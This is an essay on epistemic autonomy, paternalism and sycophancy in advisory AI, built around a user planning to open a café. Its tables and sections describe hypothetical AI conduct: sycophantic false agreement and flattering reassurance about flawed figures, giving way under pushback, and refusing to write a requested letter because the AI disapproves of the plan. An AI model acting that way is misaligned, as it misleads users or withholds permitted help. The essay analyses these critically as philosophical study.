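# Epistemic autonomy and candid disagreement in advisory AI systems

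## What epistemic autonomy is, and how an adviser can defer or disagree

Epistemic autonomy is a person's ability to form and revise beliefs and judgements through their own assessment of reasons, including reasons for trusting other people. Philosophers developed the idea from older debates about moral and political autonomy. It now matters in practice because many people consult AI systems before deciding what to believe or do. An advisory AI system is one that a person consults about a belief or decision that remains theirs. When its assessment differs from the person's, it can defer to them or tell them it disagrees, and it is not obvious which better respects their ability to think for themselves.

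Suppose Maya plans to leave her job and put her savings into a café. She shares her cash forecast with an AI system, then asks it to write her resignation letter. The AI disagrees with her on two points. The forecast omits a tax that the café will owe, which is a factual error. Maya also seems to give too little weight to financial security, but this is a value judgement, because no fact settles how much security she should want. She hasn't asked for the AI's opinion on either point.

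### Three accounts of epistemic autonomy

The most demanding account equates epistemic autonomy with self-reliance. Matheson and Lougheed, in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the subject, quote Elizabeth Fricker's description of a thinker who "takes no one else's word for anything" and accepts only what she has found out with her own faculties. Fricker writes that anyone like us who tried to live this way would be "either paranoid, or severely cognitively lacking, or deeply rationally incoherent". John Hardwig argued similarly in 1985 that a person who pursued this independence on every question would end up with crude and untested beliefs, since nobody has the time or the ability to check everything.

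Under a strict reading of the account, Maya could not take advice, if taking advice means believing something because an adviser says it. She could not accept the AI's word that the café owes the tax, nor an accountant's, nor even the tax authority's published rates, which are also somebody's say-so. A narrower kind of help might still be allowed. Matheson and Lougheed borrow an example from Allan Hazlett, in which a baseball fan stands on a friend's shoulders to see whether a runner has stolen second base. The fan depends on the friend but sees the runner for himself. An AI that points to the gap in the forecast and lets Maya do the sum helps her in a similar way. But she still has to get the tax rate from someone, so the strict ideal fails even in the case that seems most favorable to it.

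A more workable account defines autonomy in terms of reasons. Tanesini, in *Intellectual Autonomy and Its Vices*, argues that a person holds a belief autonomously when she is answerable for it, meaning that she can give reasons for it and weigh the reasons for alternatives. Someone who goes sailing without checking the weather forecast is answerable for a poor decision, because she was able to consider staying ashore. A guru's indoctrinated follower is not answerable for his beliefs, because he cannot entertain the possibility that the guru is wrong, even if he can recite reasons fluently. A person who believes something only because someone told her is still autonomous, provided she can consider reasons for distrusting the speaker. Thomas Scanlon proposed a similar formula in 1972, in which the autonomous person may rely on the judgement of others if she can offer independent reasons for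 thinking it likely to be correct and weighs it against contrary evidence. The definition at the head of this section is of the same kind.

Tanesini stresses that answerability sets no standard of quality, so autonomous thinking can be careless. Maya's forecast is her own work, including the mistake in it. She is already autonomous, and an adviser who corrects the mistake gives her one more reason to work with. The same account shows how a disagreeing adviser could do harm. Javier González de Prado, another contributor to the collection, argues that misleading a person into doubting her own competence can cut her off from reasons she already has. An AI that responded to the tax error by hinting that Maya is hopeless with money would be doing something similar, even though it was right about the tax.

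Kawall (2024), in *Epistemic Autonomy and the Shaping of Our Epistemic Lives*, treats epistemic autonomy as a combination of self-governance, authenticity, self-creation, independence and a reliable tendency to yield epistemic goods such as knowledge. Authenticity, the distinctive component, concerns whether a commitment expresses who the person is. Kawall's test case comes from the philosopher Maura Priest, who once changed a paper to please a referee although she believed the changes made it worse. Priest described this as handing over some of her intellectual self-governance. Kawall replies that she still made the decision herself, for professional reasons, but that it lacked authenticity. He allows that authenticity comes in degrees and that much of our thinking, such as finding out when the next train leaves, hardly involves it.

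Authenticity hardly matters for the tax, but it may matter more than anything else for the question of security. If Maya has cared for years about running her own place and never much about a financial cushion, the low weight she gives to security reflects who she is. If she picked up that attitude last month from friends who admire risk-takers, or from an AI that kept praising her boldness, it is less clearly hers, even if she can defend it with reasons. An AI that has seen only one conversation often can't tell which is the case.

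### Relying on an authority

Once strict self-reliance is set aside, the next question is how far Maya may rely on an adviser, in the sense of adopting its view because the adviser holds it. Philosophers usually call this "deference", but "relying" distinguishes it from an adviser giving way to a user. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) summarises her book-length case that relying on an authority is compatible with autonomy and even follows from it. She argues that we must place some trust in our own faculties, because we can't test them without using them. Since other people have the same general kind of faculties, consistency requires some trust in theirs too. Some people are also better placed than we are on particular subjects, and a person who governs her own beliefs conscientiously will notice this and rely on them on those subjects.

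For Zagzebski, the reliance is justified by the person's own conscientious judgement that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working the matter out herself. Maya's autonomy would lie in choosing whom to trust. Zagzebski accepts that a GPS system can be an authority in this sense, though she thinks trust between people adds something a navigation device cannot supply.

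Zagzebski's most disputed claim, the preemption thesis, is that the authority's belief replaces the reasons Maya already had rather than simply adding to them. Baril's review of Zagzebski's book, *Epistemic Authority*, describes a companion condition that the reason to adopt the authority's belief does not depend on its content. If the authority had believed something else, one should have believed that instead.

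The main argument for replacement, which Zagzebski takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is that it gives the believer a better track record. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI answers yes-or-no questions about tax correctly 90 per cent of the time and Maya 70 per cent, and that their errors are independent. Out of a hundred questions they will disagree on 34, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. If Maya always follows the AI, she will be right 90 times. If she sides with herself in half of the disagreements, picked at random, she will be right 80 times. Arnon Keren objected that a believer, unlike someone deciding whether to sell shares, can also suspend judgement, and may sometimes do better to suspend than to follow the expert. Zagzebski answered that the authority can also recommend suspending judgement, and that following this advice too will give the better record.

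But on seven of those hundred questions, Maya is right and the AI is wrong. If she can recognise some of them, perhaps because she has information the AI lacks, she would be foolish to discard her own reasons. This is the appeal of the total-evidence view, which treats an authority's word as strong evidence to be weighed with everything else. Trent Dougherty, who defends a version of it, doubts that people can set their own reasons aside. Zagzebski concedes that the psychology deserves a closer look, but maintains that trust in oneself is more basic than evidence, and that even someone who only weighs evidence will find good grounds for treating certain people as authoritative. Christoph Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), calls the replacement view "Hobbesian" and argues that it gives problematic results.

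In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies this dispute to AI systems that reliably outperform their users in some domain, and sides with total evidence. He argues that the standard objections to replacement are stronger when the authority is a machine. Users who know that a system has an excellent record may assume it has already taken their own reasons into account. Human experts hesitate or contradict themselves, which alerts the listener to possible errors, but a system may show no such signs. If a system gives a verdict without reasons, a user who has discarded her own reasons has none left. This last objection applies better to a program that reads medical scans than to a conversational system, which will produce reasons whenever asked.

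Lange's own rule tells the user to rely on a recognised artificial authority by default, and to hold back in four circumstances:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring error;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

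Where none of these exceptions applies, the user adopts the output, so in ordinary cases the rule is closer to Zagzebski's position than its name suggests. Lange also thinks that few current systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system needs sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to notice when an exception applies. Better performance would improve accuracy but do little to meet the other two requirements.

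Maya can handle the tax question without settling any of this, because she can easily check the AI's claim. But at least two of Lange's exceptions apply to the question of how much security she should want. Nobody has validated any system at judging that, and Maya knows things about how she would cope with a bad year that she hasn't told the AI. Even Zagzebski, who defends taking moral beliefs on authority, holds that moral understanding cannot come from testimony. Matheson and Lougheed report that many philosophers go further and see something wrong with taking a moral view on someone's say-so, though they see nothing odd in relying on an archaeologist for the age of an artefact.

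### When help becomes paternalism

An adviser convinced that it knows better may be tempted to do more than advise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, Gerald Dworkin proposes three conditions for calling this paternalism: one party's act or omission interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, the other has not consented, and the first party interferes only because it believes this will improve the other's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

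Dworkin finds the interference condition the hardest to pin down. Lying clearly meets it, and so does withholding information that a person has a right to have. It is less clear whether a wife limits her husband's liberty when she hides her sleeping pills because she fears he is suicidal. Because withholding information can count as interference, the condition allows for epistemic paternalism, which is interfering with a person's inquiry, without their consent, to improve their beliefs.

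The same entry distinguishes weak paternalists, who would interfere only with means that are likely to defeat a person's own ends, from strong paternalists, who would also interfere with mistaken ends. A weak paternalist may restrain a man who jumps from a window believing that he will float gently down, but only a strong paternalist may restrain him if he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. In Maya's case, the missing tax is a mistake about means, while her attitude to security is a mistake about ends, if it is a mistake at all.

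Seana Shiffrin's account (2000), which Groll (2018) quotes in full in *Paternalism and Rights*, is broader and does not require that anyone lose any liberty. On her account, a person acts paternalistically when, on a matter that legitimately lies within someone else's control, she substitutes her own judgement or agency for theirs because she regards hers as in some respect superior. Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, explains the difference with one of Shiffrin's examples. Suppose you refuse to help a friend build some shelves because you think learning carpentry would do him good and you don't trust him to learn without a push. You have treated him paternalistically without coercing anyone. If you had refused because helping was inconvenient, your refusal would not have been paternalistic. Shiffrin's definition also does not require concern for the person's good. It covers a conference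 participant who interrupts someone else's question to phrase it more eloquently, though Begon notes that few philosophers share the intuition that this is paternalistic.

The two definitions lead to different conclusions if the AI declines to write Maya's letter because it thinks her plan is imprudent. Under Dworkin's conditions, it is doubtful that the refusal is paternalistic, since she can write a resignation letter herself in ten minutes and her liberty is more or less intact. The refusal is paternalistic under Shiffrin's definition, just as it was in the shelves example.

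Telling Maya about the tax seems innocent on either view. Shiffrin regards discussion and reasoned persuasion as respectful of a person's agency, although George Tsai has argued that even giving someone good reasons can be paternalistic when it pre-empts her own deliberation. On Jonathan Quong's rival definition, which Begon also discusses, paternalism is insulting because it involves a negative judgement about someone's ability to choose well once she has the relevant information. Telling Maya something she couldn't be blamed for not knowing involves no such judgement, but pressing her about security after she has all the facts very likely does.

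Shiffrin and Quong both treat the adviser's motive as decisive, but with an AI system it is unclear where to look for one. The best candidate may be the developers' reasons for training the system to warn or refuse in cases like Maya's.

### Four ways to defer and four strengths of disagreement

An adviser defers when its assessment differs from the user's but it says it agrees, stays silent or gives way. Candid disagreement means telling the user that its assessment differs, and why, while leaving the decision to them.

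| | What the adviser does | In Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring | Silence | Maya asks for comments on her forecast, and the AI discusses other items without mentioning the tax |
| | Agreement | The AI tells her the figures look sound |
| | Giving way under pushback | The AI raises the tax, Maya replies that she has been over the numbers, and the AI withdraws the point |
| | Compliance without comment | The AI writes the letter and says nothing about the plan |
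| Disagreeing | Adding a fact | The AI notes that the forecast has no line for the tax |
| | Stating a view | The AI says that the plan seems to leave her too exposed |
| | Arguing for it | The AI explains why, for instance by working out how long her savings would last if takings fell short |
| | Refusing to help | The AI declines to write the letter |

An adviser defers only if it gives way without having learned anything new. If Maya answers that she entered the tax under "wages", the AI should drop the point because its assessment no longer differs from hers. Compliance without comment is the hardest of the four to judge. Maya wanted a letter, and a typist would have typed it and said nothing, but the AI had read the forecast, which a typist would not usually have done.

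Adding a fact is the mildest form of disagreement, and it works well for the tax question because Maya can draw the conclusion herself. The AI has no fact quite as neutral to offer about security. It could mention how many new cafés fail early, but by choosing that fact over others it would already be steering her.

Each of the milder responses can give Maya something to think about, but refusing to help, by itself, gives her no further reason to change her mind and makes her plan slightly harder to carry out. For this reason, a refusal with no explanation is hardly candid disagreement.

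This is why disagreeing with a person's beliefs should be distinguished from controlling their decision. Overriding a person means acting against their decision or removing their chance to make it, and an adviser can avoid both no matter how strongly it disagrees. The AI could dispute Maya's forecast line by line and then write her an excellent letter. It could also voice no disagreement and quietly write a letter so vague that her manager reads it as a request for a chat, which would take part of the decision away from her without her knowing the AI objected. Openly refusing to write the letter is more honest, because she knows the AI won't help and can write it herself or ask someone else. The fewer alternatives she has, though, the closer a refusal comes to overriding her.

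### Sycophancy and ordinary courtesy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the evidence warrants. It overlaps with deferring, but an adviser might defer just once, and on principle, because it considers the matter the user's business. A sycophantic system may also have no contrary assessment to withhold. If it accepts Maya's figures without checking them, it never forms a view that differs from hers.

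In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) argue that agreement alone is not enough to identify sycophancy. They propose a test with three conditions. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of herself, the system's response shifts towards that cue, and the shift compromises accuracy, independent reasoning or appropriate correction. They judge the third condition by asking whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have said something materially different. A response can meet all three conditions without containing a false statement.

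They also describe four mechanisms, some of which match the ways of deferring. The AI can directly endorse a user's claim, reverse its position under pressure without new evidence, or build on a flawed premise, as it would if it wrote Maya's letter as though the finances were settled. It can also offer praise or reassurance that distorts the user's understanding, which is the mechanism most easily mistaken for politeness.

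The same words can be polite in one reply and misleading in another. Suppose the AI begins, "Congratulations, this takes courage." The greeting is a courtesy if the next paragraph points out the missing tax, but if only the letter follows, it may leave Maya thinking that someone has checked her plan and found it sound. Designers want conversational systems to be polite and warm, as Li and colleagues point out, and users are more satisfied when they are, so a warm tone is poor evidence of whether a reply is sycophantic. Measured rates of sycophancy therefore depend on how researchers distinguish it from courtesy.

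Asking what an honest adviser would have said works well enough for the tax, because any competent adviser who had read the forecast would have mentioned it. It works less well for security. One honest adviser would tell Maya that she is underrating it, while another, equally honest, would consider that none of an adviser's business and write the letter. Whether the second adviser respected Maya or failed her is the question in dispute, and the test cannot settle it without assuming an answer.

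## The case for deferring to the user

An adviser who writes Maya's letter without comment can defend that choice on the principle that an advisory AI should answer truthfully when asked for its opinion and otherwise keep its disagreements to itself. The AI still may not lie, and Maya can get its view of her plan at any time by asking. Four arguments support this principle, based on what users know, the respect an adviser owes them, the AI's skill at arguing, and the number of people it talks to.

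### The user's knowledge and authority

The simplest argument runs as follows:

1. Maya knows more than the AI does about her circumstances and about what she wants from her life.
2. She will live with the consequences of the decision, and the AI will not.
3. The person who knows most about a decision and has most at stake in it should have authority over it.
4. So the AI should leave the decision to her and volunteer no opinion about it.

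The AI has read one forecast and one request for a letter. Neither shows whether Maya's employer is about to close her department, whether her sister has offered to cover the rent, or whether she has spent two years talking the plan over with people in the trade. Her plan may be a considered response to such facts, even if it seems to the AI to show too little concern for security.

The argument is stronger when a choice will change the person who makes it. Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, claims that people have a moral right to discover for themselves who they will become through such choices. The University of Cambridge's summary of his work describes them as choices to have experiences that teach us what they are like and also change our core preferences, values and desires. Running a café could well be one of these experiences. Neither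 Maya nor the AI can know how much she will care about a financial cushion after three years of it, so the AI is badly placed to tell her she is giving the cushion too little weight. By the university's account, telling an adult friend not to take a job may already violate the right, and telling Maya to keep hers would be much the same.

According to Christ's College, Cambridge, Akhlaghi, a philosopher there, accepts that some advice a person has asked for, such as factual information, can be permissible, and that other considerations can outweigh the right. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025) challenges every part of his account. Even if the right exists, it isn't obvious that giving an opinion infringes it, because if Maya hears that the plan leaves her exposed and opens the café anyway, she will still find out for herself who she becomes.

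The argument's last step is weak. A client has the final word on the design of her house, but an architect who notices that the stairs won't fit still tells her. Someone with authority over a decision gets to settle it, and can still hear other people's opinions first. Also, the premise about knowledge is true of Maya's aims but probably false of the tax, and the AI can ask for any facts it lacks about her life.

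A defender of deferring can answer that Maya also knows best when an outside opinion would help. In *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, Simpson (2022) argues that an inquirer's interests and temperament affect when she should gather outside evidence and when she should think alone. Someone who has collected advice for two years may need to stop collecting it. This is a good reason not to press opinions about security on Maya, but it doesn't justify leaving an arithmetic error uncorrected.

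### Respect for the user's judgement

Philosophers often treat reasoning with people as the respectful way to influence them. Cholbi (2016) points out that John Stuart Mill listed reasoning and persuading among the permissible means of moving others to act. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that even this can be paternalistic. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, sets out the three conditions that Tsai considers jointly sufficient:

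- the adviser acts out of distrust in the other person's capacity to gather and weigh evidence in a way that serves her well-being;
- the adviser conveys this distrust, directly or indirectly;
- the adviser intrudes on her deliberation and prevents the independent engagement with reasons that a self-determined decision requires.

Tsai's main example concerns Claire, who has another month to choose between offers from several law schools and several doctoral programmes in philosophy. Her father, Peter, doubts that she will consider everything she should, and that same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data, labour-market forecasts and testimonials about the climate for women in both professions. He makes it clear that he wants her to choose law, and he is not open to changing his mind. Although everything he shows her may be accurate, Tsai thinks he has treated her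 paternalistically, because she can no longer work through the question in her own way and at her own pace, and she can see from the timing that he didn't trust her to.

From this example one can build an argument for deferring:

1. Offering reasons is disrespectful when it meets Tsai's three conditions.
2. An AI that criticises a plan without being asked usually meets them.
3. So an AI should not criticise plans unless someone asks it to.

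Maya asked for a letter. If the AI replies that she is underrating security, it reopens a question she had closed, and she will naturally infer that it doubts whether she has thought about security properly. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, consider advice more disrespectful when it comes after a person has made up her mind, because it then implies that she has already chosen badly, not just that she is likely to. They add that such late advice can cause needless self-doubt.

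Mitchell and Douglas also ask who has the standing to give advice. In their example, Bertha is deciding whether to end an unplanned pregnancy, and Alice, an acquaintance, has convincing reasons that Bertha hasn't asked to hear. A close friend might be entitled to offer them, but it is not Alice's place to insist on them. Tsai explains the difference in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*. Friends have a shared history and have let each other see their weaknesses, so a friend's worry about whether we can manage alone need not be insulting. An AI that has known Maya for ten minutes has no such history with her, so it is in Alice's position.

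In the same chapter, though, Tsai argues that paternalism from institutions usually insults us less than paternalism from people we know. Hearing an official announce that Americans need to save more money is different from hearing an in-law say that you do. An AI's remark falls somewhere between the two. It addresses Maya personally, but the AI may mention missing taxes to anyone whose forecast lacks them. If she knows that, she has little reason to feel singled out.

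Among Tsai's critics, Bondy (2024) argues in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?* that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, and that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. One plausible reason is that Peter argues towards a conclusion he has fixed in advance and won't listen to a reply. If those are the faults, an adviser can avoid them and still give reasons. For example, an AI can mention the tax to Maya and drop the point when she explains that she entered it under "wages".

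Galley accepts that unrequested persuasion can meet all three conditions but replies that each is a matter of degree. Any attempt to persuade involves some distrust, because people don't offer reasons to someone they believe has already weighed them all. Peter would have done little wrong if he had suspected only that Claire had missed a particular statistic, had mentioned it tentatively and had been willing to hear her side. Tsai himself allows that hedging and prefacing can make otherwise unacceptable persuasion acceptable. Galley's reply works very well for the tax case, where the AI suspects only that Maya has missed one item, but less well for the security case, where the AI doubts her judgement and hedging may make that doubt more polite without removing it.

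*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees with Tsai that rational persuasion isn't always respectful, but argues that the objectionable cases are wrong because they go against the person's will. This account may be more useful than Tsai's for an AI, because the test depends on what Maya wants and not on a machine's motives. It is also stricter, since an opinion Maya doesn't want is still unwanted when given tactfully. But Maya hasn't said what she wants. Most people who share a forecast would be annoyed to learn later that their adviser had noticed a missing tax and kept quiet. It is much harder to guess whether they would want the adviser's opinion on how they live.

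The respect argument is strongest when a belief is part of who someone is. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, discusses beliefs that people hold largely for personal reasons, such as belonging to a group, while taking them as proof of their own good reasoning. Suppose a user asks an AI to correct the grammar of a post about immigration, and the AI also rebuts his argument. Marshall would say that the AI has three ways to argue, each with a drawback. It can ignore what the belief does for the user, which is insensitive. It can tell him that he believes it to fit in with his friends, which is uncivil. Or it can shape its case around his need to fit in without telling him, which is manipulative. Marshall still thinks that persuasion can sometimes be justified, and describes himself as in favour of it, but this user asked only for help with grammar.

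### The AI's skill at arguing

Tsai's worry would apply to a clumsy adviser as much as to a brilliant one. A separate argument applies only to advisers who argue well:

1. A capable AI can find good reasons for or against almost any position.
2. A person who hears a stream of good reasons for one side, and can't produce as many for the other, will tend to move towards the first side whether or not it is correct.
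3. Someone moved in this way has not governed her own belief, even if everything she heard was true.
4. So an AI should not argue against a user's view unless the user asks it to.

The third premise sounds odd, because people usually contrast manipulation with giving good reasons. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, rejects the standard account, which holds that a manipulator must bypass or subvert the other person's rational capacities. He imagines someone who plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months and prepares for it by giving you only sensible advice and sound arguments until then. He has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Your reasoning has worked perfectly throughout, and you have gained true beliefs, but if you found his diary you would rightly conclude that he had been manipulating you. In another of Gorin's cases, a presidential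 candidate who cares only about global warming argues persuasively for whatever other policies are popular, so that she can win and then cut emissions in ways most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies may even be the right ones. He argues that manipulators choose reasons because they work, and good reasons often work better than bad ones.

A truthful adviser has even more room to steer a decision by choosing which facts to present and how to frame them. Gorin describes a doctor who wants a ninety-year-old patient to turn down a treatment that 90 per cent of patients survive. The doctor tells her, truthfully, that 10 per cent do not, and she refuses it. An AI that disapproved of Maya's plan could do the same by quoting the failure rates of cafés.

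Mitchell and Douglas show how far this can go while still counting as rational persuasion. On their definition, it is enough that one person brings another to adopt an attitude, does so only by giving reasons, succeeds because the other recognises those reasons, and intends all of this. They then list five features that can make influence wrong:

- it interferes with autonomy;
- it induces a mistake;
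- it treats the person as less than an equal;
- it causes harm;
- it comes from someone without the standing to exert it.

Rational persuasion can mislead people. In one example, Daphne knows that the corner shop is closed but wants Charles to think it is open. She truthfully tells him that it normally opens at this hour, that this matches the hours posted in the window, and that none of the regular customers he has talked to today mentioned a closure. Charles draws the wrong conclusion from good evidence.

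Mitchell and Douglas believe that such persuasion is easier online, partly because the internet holds some evidence for nearly every view and partly because software can match a message to the person most likely to accept it. A conversational AI can do both, since it can draw on a vast store of material and has just read Maya's forecast. Mitchell and Douglas also cite an experiment by Sander van der Linden and colleagues, in which participants heard that 97 per cent of climate experts accept human-caused climate change and that 31,000 supposed scientists had signed a petition against it. Hearing both messages did not significantly change what participants believed about the scientific consensus. Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, adds that a layperson looking for a healthier diet can't judge how strong the competing reasons are,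 so her decision may depend on which side reached her first.

These examples do not establish that an AI should keep quiet. Gorin shows that someone can manipulate with good reasons, but not that good reasons usually manipulate. His liar and his candidate, like Daphne, depend on hiding what they are doing, and candid disagreement removes much of that concealment. An AI can tell Maya that it thinks the plan leaves her too exposed, give its main reason and add the best consideration on the other side. She then knows which view it favors and can discount its argument accordingly. Marin blames toxic surroundings in the title, which suggests a similar remedy. Mitchell and Douglas confine their analysis to persuaders who have intentions and leave open whether software can persuade in their sense.

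A more damaging objection is that the AI is also persuasive when it agrees. If it can find good reasons against almost anything, it can also find ten good reasons for opening a café, and Maya, who already wants to open one, is likely to be easily persuaded. The argument therefore supports restraint in arguing for either side. How much restraint depends partly on how much AI systems change people's minds, which experiments would need to measure. In the meantime, the argument counts far more against a long campaign about Maya's savings than against one sentence about a tax.

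### One adviser for many people

The fourth argument concerns what happens when many people consult the same system:

1. A widely used AI brings roughly the same leanings to every conversation.
2. If it volunteers them, its users' opinions will drift towards those leanings and so towards one another.
3. People need a variety of opinions around them in order to notice and correct their own mistakes.
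4. So a widely used AI should not volunteer its leanings.

Suppose a million people a year show the AI a plan like Maya's, and its remark about security persuades 2 in every 100 of them, or 20,000 people, to keep their jobs. If each had asked a friend instead, some friends would have been too cautious and others too bold, and their errors would partly have cancelled out. But if the AI is slightly too cautious, all its errors point the same way, and because each user hears the remark in private, nobody is likely to notice the pattern.

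Maya herself can also be misled. Suppose she asks three friends about the café, they all advise against it, and she takes this as three separate judgements. If each friend had already asked the same AI, she has heard one judgement three times. Epistemic autonomy includes assessing one's reasons for trusting other people, which is harder when their opinions share a hidden source.

The argument is weak when applied to facts, because nothing valuable is lost if a million café forecasts all include the right tax. Silence also has an effect at this scale, since an AI that never mentions a common omission leaves it uncorrected in all of those forecasts.

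The worry about converging opinions is more serious on questions like security, where reasonable people differ, but it doesn't quite support the principle of speaking only when asked. If a million users ask the AI for its view and it gives them all the same one, their opinions may converge just as much as if it had volunteered that view. The argument counts against giving everyone the same verdict on a question of values, whether or not they asked for it. Developers might try to avoid uniformity by having the system raise different considerations with different people. But Mitchell, in a separate article on targeted audiences, warns that a communicator who chooses who sees which arguments is liable to mislead them, even when every argument is rational.

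### Users who ask only for agreement

Maya might settle the matter herself by adding to her request that she has made up her mind and wants the AI to be supportive. Tsai discusses the idea that consent is a "normative power", meaning that people who give it change how others may treat them. He doubts that consent explains why friends may interfere in each other's lives, because most friendships develop without anyone agreeing to terms. A user, however, can state terms to an AI explicitly in a single sentence.

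Marshall suggests that fully informed, rational consent can remove the disrespect from an act altogether, while a good outcome would only outweigh the disrespect and might leave the persuader owing an apology. If that is right, and if Maya knows that people disagree about how much security to want, then her request is enough to make silence on that subject respectful, because she has a fair idea of what she is declining to hear. Her request also makes a warm tone appropriate and rules out lectures.

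It is less clear that Maya has consented to not hearing about the tax, because she doesn't know there is anything to hear. People can decline information without knowing its content, as when they ask friends not to reveal the end of a film, but they know what kind of information they are declining. A request to be supportive most naturally means "don't argue with me about whether to go", and few people who made it would expect the AI to stay silent about a mistake in a spreadsheet. The AI could promise not to argue about the decision and ask whether she wants to hear about an item missing from the forecast. That question reveals that something is missing, so a user who wants complete silence has to say so plainly in advance. Maya also can't consent for anyone else. If half of the savings belong to her partner, the partner hasn't agreed to an adviser who keeps quiet about mistakes.

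Now suppose she wants the AI not only to keep quiet about its doubts but to tell her the plan is sound. If she understands that it would say so about any plan, the praise encourages her without deceiving anyone, but she learns nothing about the café from it. If she starts to treat the praise as an assessment, perhaps by telling her partner that the AI checked the figures, it does deceive her, and she never agreed to that. Her consent therefore covers encouragement only while she recognises it as encouragement. Once she asks in earnest whether the numbers add up, she is asking for the AI's opinion, and her earlier request no longer applies.

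### Silence, giving way and false agreement

The case for complying without comment is strongest when the disagreement is about values. The AI knows little about Maya's life, its criticism would question her judgement, and repeating that criticism to everyone could make opinion more uniform. The AI can write the letter without mentioning security.

The case for staying silent about the tax is much weaker. If Maya asked for comments on the forecast, the principle itself requires the AI to mention the omission. If she asked only for the letter, none of the four arguments gives the AI a strong reason to keep quiet. Maya has no special knowledge of a tax she has overlooked, and pointing out one missing line neither disparages her judgement nor overwhelms her with argument.

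Giving way under pushback can mean dropping the point or falsely agreeing. When Maya replies that she has been over the numbers, Tsai's concern about intrusion and the worry about the AI's skill at arguing are both reasons for the AI to stop pressing. But it can stop while saying that it still doesn't see the tax in the forecast. It would be false agreement to tell her that she has convinced it when she hasn't.

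None of the arguments supports misleading Maya. Her authority over the decision is worth less to her if the AI has misinformed her about it. Telling her that faulty figures are sound to spare her feelings shows at least as much distrust of her as Peter showed of Claire, who did receive accurate information. It also induces a mistake, which Mitchell and Douglas count among the things that make influence wrong, and a system that did this as policy would mislead many people at once. The AI can also mislead by implication. If it reviews the rent, the wages and the price of coffee beans and then wishes Maya luck, she will reasonably assume that it found nothing else wrong.

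## The case that withholding disagreement is itself paternalistic

Keeping quiet can be a way of managing someone, although the case for deferring treats silence as the safe default and puts the burden of justification on the adviser who speaks. If the AI says nothing about the missing tax because it expects Maya to take the news badly, it has judged what she can handle and acted on that judgement without telling her. Several philosophers have argued that this kind of silence is paternalistic, and they can draw on the best-known opponent of paternalism for support.

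### Mill's line between persuading and compelling

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, never for the adult's own good. But he thought that believing someone is about to choose badly is a good reason to reason with them, persuade them or entreat them, though not to force them. He later allowed people to press unsolicited advice on someone, provided that person remains the final judge. He also wished that people could point out one another's faults more freely than the manners of his day permitted.

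Mill drew the line there partly because people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders do. An outsider who takes over a decision will often get it wrong, and the person then has to live with the mistake. A mistaken warning does much less harm, because the person can ignore it. Mill also thought that mental powers, like muscles, improve only with use, and that people use them when they weigh an argument but not when they are compelled. And because everyone is fallible, people need discussion as well as experience to correct their errors. On his view, we are entitled to act confidently on an opinion only if others have been free to contradict it. An adviser who never contradicts Maya therefore takes away part of what would justify her confidence in the forecast.

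In Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. Maya's café is a similar risk, and there is plenty of time to warn her.

Still, Mill's principle is about compulsion, and an AI that writes a resignation letter without voicing its disagreement compels nobody. On Mill's account, the AI may speak and has good reasons to, but showing that its silence wrongs Maya requires a further argument.

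### Giving up on someone

Galley offers such an argument. David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, stops at a diner and talks to Rebecca, a waitress who is five months pregnant. She plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes the government has falsified the science. David has the evidence ready, since he is about to present it to an audience, but he decides that Rebecca can't weigh it properly and says nothing. Galley thinks David has treated her paternalistically, although he did nothing to her and she will never find out. On his account, this happens when an adviser:

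- distrusts the other person's capacity to engage with his reasons;
- avoids trying to persuade her because of that distrust;
- assumes that he is the better judge of her competence.

The account extends Shiffrin's definition, which doesn't require concern for the other person's welfare. David's silence would not meet Dworkin's conditions, because he has given up on Rebecca and isn't trying to benefit her.

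Galley explains the insult with P. F. Strawson's idea of the "objective attitude", in which we treat someone as a thing to manage rather than a person to reason with. He recommends that David attribute Rebecca's view to an error, such as relying on poor sources, rather than an incapacity. People can correct errors, so it makes sense to offer them evidence. The equivalent mistake with Maya would be to read her plan as a symptom of exhaustion and respond only by soothing her. She may well be exhausted, but she has also made a forecast that someone could discuss with her.

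We can distrust someone without giving up on them. When a family confronts an alcoholic relative about his drinking, they doubt that he will look after himself without help, but they trust him to recognise the problem once they describe it. If they stay away because they think he could never recognise it, they have given up on his judgement too.

This makes David similar to Peter, the father in Tsai's example who overwhelmed his daughter with reasons to choose law school. Both men doubt the other person's ability to think, but Peter responds by saying far too much and David by saying nothing. If both are paternalistic, whether speaking or staying silent is respectful depends largely on the reason for it. Galley accepts that people often have innocent reasons for silence, such as lacking the evidence to make a good case or thinking that two worldviews are too far apart for argument to help.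 These exceptions fit Maya's attitude to security quite well, but they don't fit the tax, where the AI has a specific fact that she could check in minutes.

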